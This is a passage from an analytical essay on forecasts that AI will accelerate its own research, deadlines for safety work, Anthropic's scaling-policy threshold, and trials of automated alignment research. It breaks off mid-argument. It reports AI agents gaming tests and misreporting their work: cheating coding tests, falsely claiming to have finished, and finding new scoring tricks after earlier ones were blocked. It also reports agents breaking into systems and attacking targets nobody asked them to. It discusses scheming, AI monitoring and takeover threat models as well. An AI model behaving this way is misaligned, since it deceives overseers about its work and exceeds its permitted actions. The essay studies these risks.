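The February date also relies on simulated futures that the model rarely produced. The new estimate keeps only those in which the speed-up reached at least 1.7 by November. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of that at under 4 percent. Keeping only those runs is reasonable if one of them matches the real future, but if the model failed because it left something out, they may be no better than the discarded ones. Lifland and colleagues looked for the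 cause of the failure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

### Whether the November forecasts went too far

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of what METR found but not the forecast that followed. What METR saw at Anthropic is evidence about automating AI research. It isn't evidence about how well AI will master fields where data are hard to collect, a later step that many people who expect slow progress think will be the difficult one.

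He also questions how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. One of Greenblatt's models implies that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

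His other argument uses a simple way to test people's claims about their own speed. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, and Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven. On the rough rule that extra speed is worth its square in extra staff, a team working seven times as fast is worth 49 times as many people. Anthropic should then be willing to lose 98 percent of its researchers to keep its AI:

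1 − 1/7² ≈ 98%

OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up about 40 percent of the team to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of about 1.3:

√(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3

This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The OpenAI researchers would still have had GPT-5.2, so 1.3 is the gain over an older model, not over working without AI.

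Tadepalli also points out that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, although its reported results on research automation look weaker than what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI's help with research already determined which company led, we would expect Anthropic's lead to be growing. But DeepMind may have made up for weaker AI with more hardware, and Anthropic's unreleased models may still be ahead.

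### Extending Anthropic's automation figures

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, made a simpler projection by extending the trend in the data from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mowshowitz quotes his result, which is that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and "plausibly near full automation" would follow by the end of that year.

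In spring 2026, Todd thought an intelligence explosion was three to four years away if existing trends continued, or one to two if progress was accelerating. His new dates are close to the short end of that range. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration METR measured keeps compounding.

Todd's answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. If it keeps rising in a straight line, by about 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead roughly half of the work by February 2027 and nearly all of it by early 2028. But technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of the work Claude leads to the work it doesn't would grow by a constant factor. That ratio rose about 35-fold in six months, from 1/99 to 26/74.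 Another rise of the same size would take Claude's share to 92 percent by February 2027. We can't tell from two data points which curve is right, or whether the trend will flatten when only the hardest work is left.

Narayanan argues that even a rise to 100 percent would not amount to an intelligence explosion. He notes that AI already writes nearly all of the code at software companies, yet they still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI doing the tasks that people understand well enough to specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. On Anthropic's scale, the share of fully autonomous work is still zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate for the step he considers most important.

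His precedent is a strong reason not to treat the automation figures as measures of speed. It is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes that AI will stay poor at the work in between, and he grants that AI's present limits in creativity and judgement could soon disappear. His remaining argument is that researchers can measure output immediately but recognise real progress only in hindsight, so a lab may increase its output without learning more.

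### How earlier forecasts have done

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own. Most were too slow. The table sets some of them beside two from other forecasters:

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: best FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |
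| Todd, August 2025: best LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026: 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: best SWE-bench Verified score (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the previous year's faster trend would last, so he forecast a rate between that trend and the slower one before it. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

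Forecasters underestimated AI progress most on tests with checkable answers, but Todd and most others correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The record is therefore a better reason to bring forward forecasts for automated coding than for AI that surpasses professionals in every occupation.

Forecasts of the research speed-up are the most relevant here and the hardest to score. Second Thoughts noted that, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the speed-up had reached only 17 percent of what *AI 2027* predicted for that point. The figure was low partly because the group had reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. After METR's report, the group put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in less than a year may reflect real acceleration, but it also shows how much the score depends on whose estimate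 one uses.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, he put the speed-up for engineering work at 1.6 times and for AI progress as a whole at about 1.15. METR's central figures imply 1.7, well above his range. But METR said it would not be surprised if overall progress had sped up by only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, progress without it would be at 1.06, and

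research speed-up = 1.3 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.2

That is inside Greenblatt's range. At the other end, where progress has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1. His forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is uncertain enough that he could still be right.

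## When safety work must be finished

Some forecasts leave decades to prepare for the intermediate stage, and others leave about a year. A short warning matters most for work that people must finish before the stage begins, rather than work they can do during it.

In Second Thoughts, Newman gives two reasons for studying intermediate superintelligence, and both concern when safety work must be done. People must be able to manage smarter systems safely by "the date at which we begin to achieve intermediate superintelligence", but "much of the critical work for ensuring safety" will probably happen during that stage.

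These claims are consistent only if different parts of the safety work have different deadlines. People need to be able to manage the first systems that are slightly better than they are by the start of the stage, but they can use the stage itself to work out how to manage the much stronger systems that come later. Newman doesn't make this distinction, but his reasons imply it, because researchers can't practise alignment on such capable AI, or use it for safety research, until it exists. If the stage lasts only months, rather than the years or decades he expected, more of the work has to be done before it starts.

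### What has to be ready at the start

Some safety measures must be ready at the start because people can't safely use the first systems without them. Others take so long that, if the stage is short, it will end before anyone finishes them. Most safety work on later systems can wait.

| Work | When people need it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what AI can do inside a lab, and monitoring of what it does | At the start | The first systems will help build their own successors |
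| Ways to check safety research done by AI | At the start | All later safety work depends on them |
| Protection against theft of the models | At the start | A thief could run the same AI researchers without safeguards |
| A measure of how fast research is going | At the start | Without one, a lab may not notice that the stage has begun |
| Agreements about when to slow down | At the start | Negotiations can take years |
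| Alignment methods for vastly superhuman AI | During the stage | Nobody has such a system to study, and AI may help with the research |
| Tools for examining new kinds of AI | During the stage | Nobody knows yet how those systems will work |

Newman's plan depends heavily on people being able to check safety research done by AI. If a slightly misaligned system helps design its successor's training, its faults could carry over, and the successor would be harder to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a similar problem in which AI, by the time it dramatically accelerates research, may also produce much of the analysis a company uses to judge whether its AI is safe. The company would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

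Strong security takes a long time to build. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, report that Anthropic found its present protections hard to build. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest redesign of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, says the strictest security standards aren't yet possible. If a lab waits to improve its security until it has an automated researcher worth stealing, it may therefore be too late to prevent the theft.

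### Where the safety tax peaks

The safety tax is the extra investment needed to keep a technology safe at a given level of capability. It arguably peaks when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, roughly the intermediate stage, rather than continuing to rise as AI becomes more powerful.

The tax is low at first because an AI about as capable as people has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to gather enough money and support to become a major power. Criminals might help it, but they would be competing with other criminals who used AI for their own ends. It would also struggle to run a leading AI lab in secret, which would take a large organisation and huge amounts of computing power. It might instead stay inside an existing lab and quietly steer the research. But the lab can watch for this and has far more physical power, so the AI would have to know much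 more than the lab about what was going on.

The safety tax falls again once the technology matures. The first useful AI systems may need many safeguards and constant supervision. With more research, developers should learn which kinds of thinking are safe and how to build systems that mostly think in those ways. Moderately superintelligent AI could work out much of the general theory before anyone builds a stronger system. Developers would also have had a lot of practice by then, though a new kind of AI could make some of it obsolete. And if everyone understood which technical paths were dangerous, companies and governments would find it easier to agree to a high safety tax.

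During intermediate superintelligence, progress in capabilities could run far ahead of progress in safety, because AI might have taken over research in one field and barely started on another. Before this stage, research in every field moves at roughly human speed, so no field can get very far ahead. Long after it, AI can do all kinds of research well, and the balance depends mainly on how people divide the computing power.

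That imbalance could favour safety instead, but capabilities research is more likely to be automated first. It is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer, and good measures make research easier to automate. Deciding which research directions are safer may also require philosophical judgement that capabilities research can probably do without.

A small calculation shows how this could raise the tax. Suppose a lab needs one unit of safety progress for every ten units of capabilities progress. Without AI, it must spend about 9 percent of its effort on safety. If AI makes capabilities work four times as productive and safety work twice as productive, the share rises to about 17 percent:

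0.1 × 4 ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 2) ≈ 17%

If AI doubled the productivity of safety work but not of other work, the share would fall to about 5 percent. So applying AI to safety early could help a great deal. AI that helped companies or countries reach agreements might also make them more able to bear a high tax, if it arrived before the peak.

The argument relies on reasoning, not measurements, and its originator was not very confident in it. The fall after the peak is the weaker part, because it assumes that moderately superintelligent AI has time to work out the theory before much stronger AI appears. In some growth models, the last part of the stage takes only weeks, which might not be enough. The claim about measurement has better support, since AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers.

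### Whether AI will be good at philosophy

A critic of the argument doubted that superintelligent AI would become good at philosophy by default. Even if developers got it to try to do what people intended, the critic gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that it would be competent enough to avoid philosophical mistakes that cause an existential catastrophe. Language models were much better at subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus, than at subjects without them. Philosophy may be the extreme case, because philosophers still disagree about so many of its questions.

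The reply distinguished two kinds of philosophical competence. Weak competence is skill at reasoning about complex questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Whether a proposed training method will keep a much smarter AI aligned may be one such question. Strong competence also covers questions of value, such as whether well-informed people would ultimately regard an outcome as terrible. AI with weak competence could help keep its successors aligned. If people had kept AI more or less aligned until then, a later alignment failure would be possible but a fairly small part of the total risk.

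This answers the objection for alignment. It doesn't show that aligned AI would give good advice about how people should use their new power, so other risks could stay high after the safety tax for alignment had fallen. Even weak competence may be slow to arrive. Models still did worse than people when METR had them rate philosophical arguments in November 2026.

### Earlier and later deadlines

Newman's deadline may be too late for some risks. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that could sabotage a lab's work in ways that made a later catastrophe much more likely. To reach it, an AI needs extensive access to sensitive systems, people who rely on it heavily, and a moderate ability to act on its own and hide what it is doing. It doesn't need to be better than people at research, since even a mediocre researcher could do great damage with access to the training code.

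By that standard, labs need good monitoring as soon as they hand important work to AI. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, well before AI could do all of AI research.

Yudkowsky and Soares tie the deadline to the ability to take over, arguing that alignment must be in place before any AI is able to kill everyone, however good that AI is at research. This could happen before or after Newman's date. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but poor at choosing experiments might be able to take over before the intermediate stage began. If a takeover requires a much larger advantage, people would have part of the stage to practise.

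According to the safety-tax argument, AI at about human level faces many obstacles, which is some reason to expect the later date. But nobody can safely test which system is the first that could take over. So the start of the stage is a reasonable working deadline for alignment, though it offers no guarantee.

People might also use AI to take over before AI could do it alone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a takeover is easier when the AI is helping people who already have considerable power. A group that used AI of intermediate ability to seize a country would also control the more capable AI that came next, so others couldn't ask an aligned superintelligence to restore the balance of power.

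### Preparation that later AI cannot do

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* answers a common argument for working only on alignment now and leaving all other preparation until later. The argument is that if superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* agrees that it is sometimes right to leave work until AI is more capable. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late, so detailed preparation for it can mostly wait.

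But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, AI might be able to disrupt public debate before it can help govern that disruption. In other cases, the chance to deal with a problem comes well before the problem does. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many drones their armies build later.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will control superintelligence. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of it, and so agree to share. Once one of them had won, it would no longer have this reason to share. AI researchers face a similar deadline. They can influence companies now by refusing to work for irresponsible ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs,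 which is roughly when the intermediate stage starts.

AI may also be unable to speed up human institutions. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and replacing a political leader or chief executive can take months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times faster, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days.

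People can also get help from AI sooner by collecting data to train it on important problems, or by changing the rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. When research is moving very fast, getting that help even a few months earlier could matter a lot.

These are strong reasons to start work on agreements and institutions early, but weaker reasons to set detailed rules now, because people may misunderstand technologies that don't exist yet.

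### A worked deadline

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much safety work might have to be done before the stage begins. Let W be the safety work needed by the end of the stage, and let D be the capabilities progress made during it, each measured in months of research at the pace before the stage began. During the stage, AI speeds up capabilities research by a factor of c and safety research by a factor of s.

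The stage then lasts D/c months on the calendar. Safety researchers get s months' worth of work done in each of them, so

work to do beforehand = W − sD/c

Suppose W and D are both 24, c is 4 and s is 2. The stage lasts 24/4 = 6 months, and researchers do 2 × 6 = 12 months' worth of safety work during it. They must do the other 12 months' worth before it starts. Other speeds give very different answers:

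| Capabilities speed-up (c) | Safety speed-up (s) | Length of the stage | Safety work to do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 months | None |
| 4 | 4 | 6 months | None |
| 4 | 2 | 6 months | 12 months' worth |
| 4 | 1 | 6 months | 18 months' worth |
| 10 | 2 | 2.4 months | About 19 months' worth |

The amount of safety work that must be done before this stage depends only on the ratio of s to c. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, a faster stage doesn't increase that amount. This is a reason to direct AI labour towards safety, as well as to slow capabilities down.

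The formula treats all safety work alike, so it can set the deadline too late. If managing the first systems requires 15 of the 24 months of work, people must do all 15 beforehand, even though the formula gives only 12. Negotiations also take calendar time. If a treaty takes two years to negotiate and the stage lasts six months, talks must start at least 18 months before the stage does, however much AI helps with other work.

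METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as they used to. If c is 2 and AI doesn't help safety research at all, the illustration again leaves 12 months of work to do beforehand. But W is by far the most uncertain number. If nobody has thought of the right approach to aligning vastly superhuman AI, researchers can't estimate how many months the work will take.

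### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic has a threshold that serves as a deadline of this kind. One of the two ways to meet it is to have models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost of employing them. That point is close to the start of the intermediate stage for AI research.

The other is "dramatic acceleration", which could come much earlier. For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it ever sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress.

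Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a lab used to get three times as much computing power each year and make its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these gave a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be

9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic's evidence about the threshold has sometimes been thin. By February 2026, its models already scored about as high as possible on most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore based its judgement of the models' capabilities, and so of the risk, mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

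By November, Anthropic's position was changing within days:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI had sped up progress, but by less than a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | It was plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July |
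| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had probably not met the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. He notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

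Anthropic had good reason to count expected progress. A benchmark can reveal a faster trend only after researchers have built the faster-improving models. In November, the company admitted that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards. If it did cross the threshold by mid-July, it took almost four months to announce this. At twice the old pace, AI would have advanced in that time as much as it previously did in nearly eight months.

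However, outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't include the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or any dates.

### What happens at the threshold

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and reports that at least one outside expert will review.

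Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that even a hostile state couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause one, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic aims to promote these measures but won't commit to them unilaterally.

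Williams and Freund explain that before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy also required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once AI reached an earlier threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The new policy dropped both the commitment to pause and the earlier threshold, though it kept all existing safeguards.

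One reason was competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive saying it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six months and the rival carries on, the rival will lead for the last three months of the pause, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

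Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that its models had reached a threshold, because the admission could force it to pause. What happened in November fits this argument. Anthropic declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly met it, and the declaration was easier to make because it no longer carried the same risk of a forced pause.

Williams and Freund worried that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models. A pause by a leading company would also have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubted that a critical risk report would get the same reaction. They still came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old policy already let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling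 Policy v3*, Karnofsky likewise said that the old commitments could easily have seemed more binding than they were.

This is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it leaves no firm deadline. If one company can't reasonably stop on its own when its safety work is late, only an agreement or a law that also covers its rivals can make the deadline binding.

### Proposals to slow down during the stage

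In September 2026, Amodei called for such a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. Leaders of several other large AI companies supported the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

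*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) recounts why Amodei thought a 2023 open letter had asked for a pause too soon. He argued that the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive people, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, AI was helping to build its successors across the industry, and a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

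His reasoning supports Newman's view that people must do much of the safety work on capable systems. But the extra time in 2023 could still have been useful, because companies could have used it for security and governments for negotiations, neither of which requires having a coherent AI agent to study.

A second essay by Amodei proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. In the worked illustration, if a speed limit cut c from 4 to 2 and s stayed at 2, there would be no safety work to do beforehand. But regulators would have to measure the speed, and even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, could only estimate it roughly.

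Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that it will accept outside evaluators, but that any other measures must apply to the whole industry. He also reads it as treating recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was studying the company's faster progress when Amodei made his appeal. A company can want a rule for everyone and still race until there is one, but its rivals then have less reason to trust its appeal.

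The timing of a slowdown also affects how much safety work it allows. Suppose all labs stop improving capabilities for six months but continue safety research. They gain six months' worth of safety work if they do this before AI can help, but 12 months' worth if they do it during the stage, when s is 2. Those 12 months are the amount missing in the main example. A pause during the stage also lets researchers study the systems that worry them.

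Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence. He considered the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of illness or old age unless advanced AI brings better medicine, so he treated delay as a serious harm. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Someone who gives more weight to future generations could reasonably accept a much longer delay.

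A late pause is also riskier. Labs would have to stop just when their AI had become most valuable, and when rivals, or anyone who stole the models, would gain most from continuing development. If the AI doing the safety research was misaligned, the extra months might produce research nobody could trust. So the plan works only if labs secure their models and learn to check AI's research before the pause begins. Governments would also need to agree in advance how to tell when it should start.

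## Safety work done during the stage: trials and incidents

A pause during the intermediate stage helps only if AI can do safety research that people can trust. Newman expected people to use AI for this research during the stage, practise alignment on systems that matter, and receive warnings serious enough to make them act. The stage has probably not begun for AI research as a whole, but early examples of all three appeared in 2026. Claude agents outscored human researchers in two alignment trials, both on problems with a clear measure of success. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' computers during tests, and both developers tightened their safeguards afterwards.

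### Each generation aligns the next

Cotra said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety work as AI improves. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a typical version of the plan. The developer starts with an AI agent that it has confirmed is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). This agent helps people work out how to align a slightly more capable successor and gather evidence that the successor isn't scheming either. If the evidence is good enough, the developer uses the successor to help align the next agent.

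People delegate more to the agents over time. At first the agents write code and run experiments, while people choose the questions and interpret the results. Later the agents propose whole lines of research and write much of the safety assessment, and people act more like a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. People hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

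The plan relies on small steps, so that aligning each new agent stays within the ability of the one before. But many small steps can add up to a large risk. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row went well would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or the agents and people might fail to find a way to align the next model, though they would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that everyone might try honestly but wrongly believe they had succeeded.

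### How an honest assessment could be wrong

Each round of the plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Some of the tasks involved in producing this estimate are easy to check, such as writing code for an experiment, but people's judgement is systematically unreliable on others.

One of the unreliable judgements is how well a test predicts real behaviour. Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the model they care about.

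Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people start out thinking there is an even chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten research papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. Then

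probability of scheming ≈ 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times as high, even if every paper is correct given its assumptions.

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a scheming test. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they can produce far more research than people have time to read. People may eventually be unable to follow some of their arguments.

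Current models sometimes misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 percent of cases. People can usually catch such errors now, but they may be harder to catch on more difficult tasks.

Science normally recovers from bad judgement through repeated testing. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", an idea they abandoned after experiments and Einstein's special relativity. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

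Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but they could not directly confirm that it had. They could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods can't properly combine uncertain answers that depend on each other, as in the example of the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing new methods on questions that experts can answer but the people supervising the AI cannot.

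All of this shows how the plan could fail, but not how often it would. The argument is strongest for the final estimate of whether a model is safe, and much weaker for the parts of alignment research that can be scored reliably.

### Two trials of AI alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic tested AI researchers on a problem of the second kind. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, the problem Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the strong one had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

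The score was the share of the performance gap that a training method recovered:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher got 60 percent of answers right and the student could reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that brought the student to 75 percent would score 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. They chose their own ideas and experiments and shared results on a forum. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since the humans mostly adjusted existing methods and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test.

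The 0.97 is therefore less informative than how well the methods transferred. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not adapted the method well enough, but also noted that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had worked with.

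The agents also cheated. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the coding data, they ran programs that they were supposed to judge without running. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after the researchers blocked them, the agents found new ones.

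*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used stricter rules and a wider range of problems. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each method had to improve results on several tests at once without making the model noticeably worse at general tasks. A separate AI monitor read the code before each run, and the final check included a test the agents had never seen.

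The agents found an improvement for each of the ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers.

Twenty-eight researchers took part, each with up to eight hours to develop a proposal. They couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure came from the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. The result is better evidence that agents can search many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour in model fees. The researchers were paid $150 an hour.

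One part of the trial more closely resembled the plan to have each generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The method needed only about 2,000 training examples.

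This result is encouraging for small steps between models of similar ability. But people had already identified the faults and built tests for them, and nobody checked whether the improvements would last through long further training on other tasks. The monitor found attempted cheating in 2.4 percent of about 1,600 transcripts. It could have missed any cheating the agents didn't mention in their reasoning.

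Success on tests like these also doesn't address the main worry of Bowkis and colleagues, which is work that has no reliable test. Chen and colleagues agree that flawed human judgement could make automating such work dangerous, and they chose their problems partly to avoid this. The trials suggest that AI can already take over a useful part of alignment research, which leaves people more time to decide what the tests should measure.

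### Crunch time

Cotra uses "crunch time" to mean the short period when AI is greatly speeding up its own development but people can still direct it. She argues that during this period companies should move much of their AI labour from making AI more capable to making it safer. The abundant AI labour that makes the period dangerous could also help people get through it.

Moving a large share of AI labour to safety might reduce capabilities research less than one would expect. Suppose safety gets 6 percent of a company's AI labour, the share of research compute that Anthropic reported spending on it. Raising this to 50 percent would give safety about eight times as much labour and still leave capabilities research with more than half of what it had. But the companies' plans to use AI for safety do not include firm commitments about how much labour they would move, or when. Without these, a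 company under pressure from rivals could keep postponing the change.

Even with extra labour, people still have to decide how far to rely on the results. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that people slow the work down if they check everything, but may "hand the AIs the power to take over" if they don't. The trials partly solve this problem, because software can check some results quickly. For other results, the speed of safety research may depend on how fast people can review them.

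### Whether people can hand over the whole job

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". He argues that building the AI that takes over the research is the last alignment work people will do, and that nobody will be able to correct their mistakes if they get it wrong. He doubts that people can do this work well when they don't agree on what they are preparing for.

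He noticed this disagreement in October, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. His working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing security holes to making sure that AI wouldn't send out space probes and take over much of the universe. He concluded that people were imagining three different levels of outcome:

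| Level | What AI does | Whether people can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Today's AI made far stronger, acting mainly through computers | Yes, in principle |
| 2 | Acts directly in the physical world, for example by running robot factories | Yes, it still reasons in terms people understand |
| 3 | Acts on ideas that people cannot grasp | No |

At the third level, an AI might not be able to get a useful opinion from people even if it asked for one. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

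The intermediate stage would mostly resemble the first level and perhaps the second, so people could still give useful feedback. His objection therefore applies more to a complete handover near the end of the stage than to using AI as a research assistant at the beginning. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because people might keep the formal right to approve each step long after they had stopped understanding what they were approving. Judges often defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, and overruling a superhuman AI's argument about its successor would be even harder.

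Conitzer also asks why two companies or countries might start the process even if both think it dangerous. In his model, each side gains 1 by starting, and each start does expected damage r to both sides. What happens depends on whether two starts are twice as dangerous as one:

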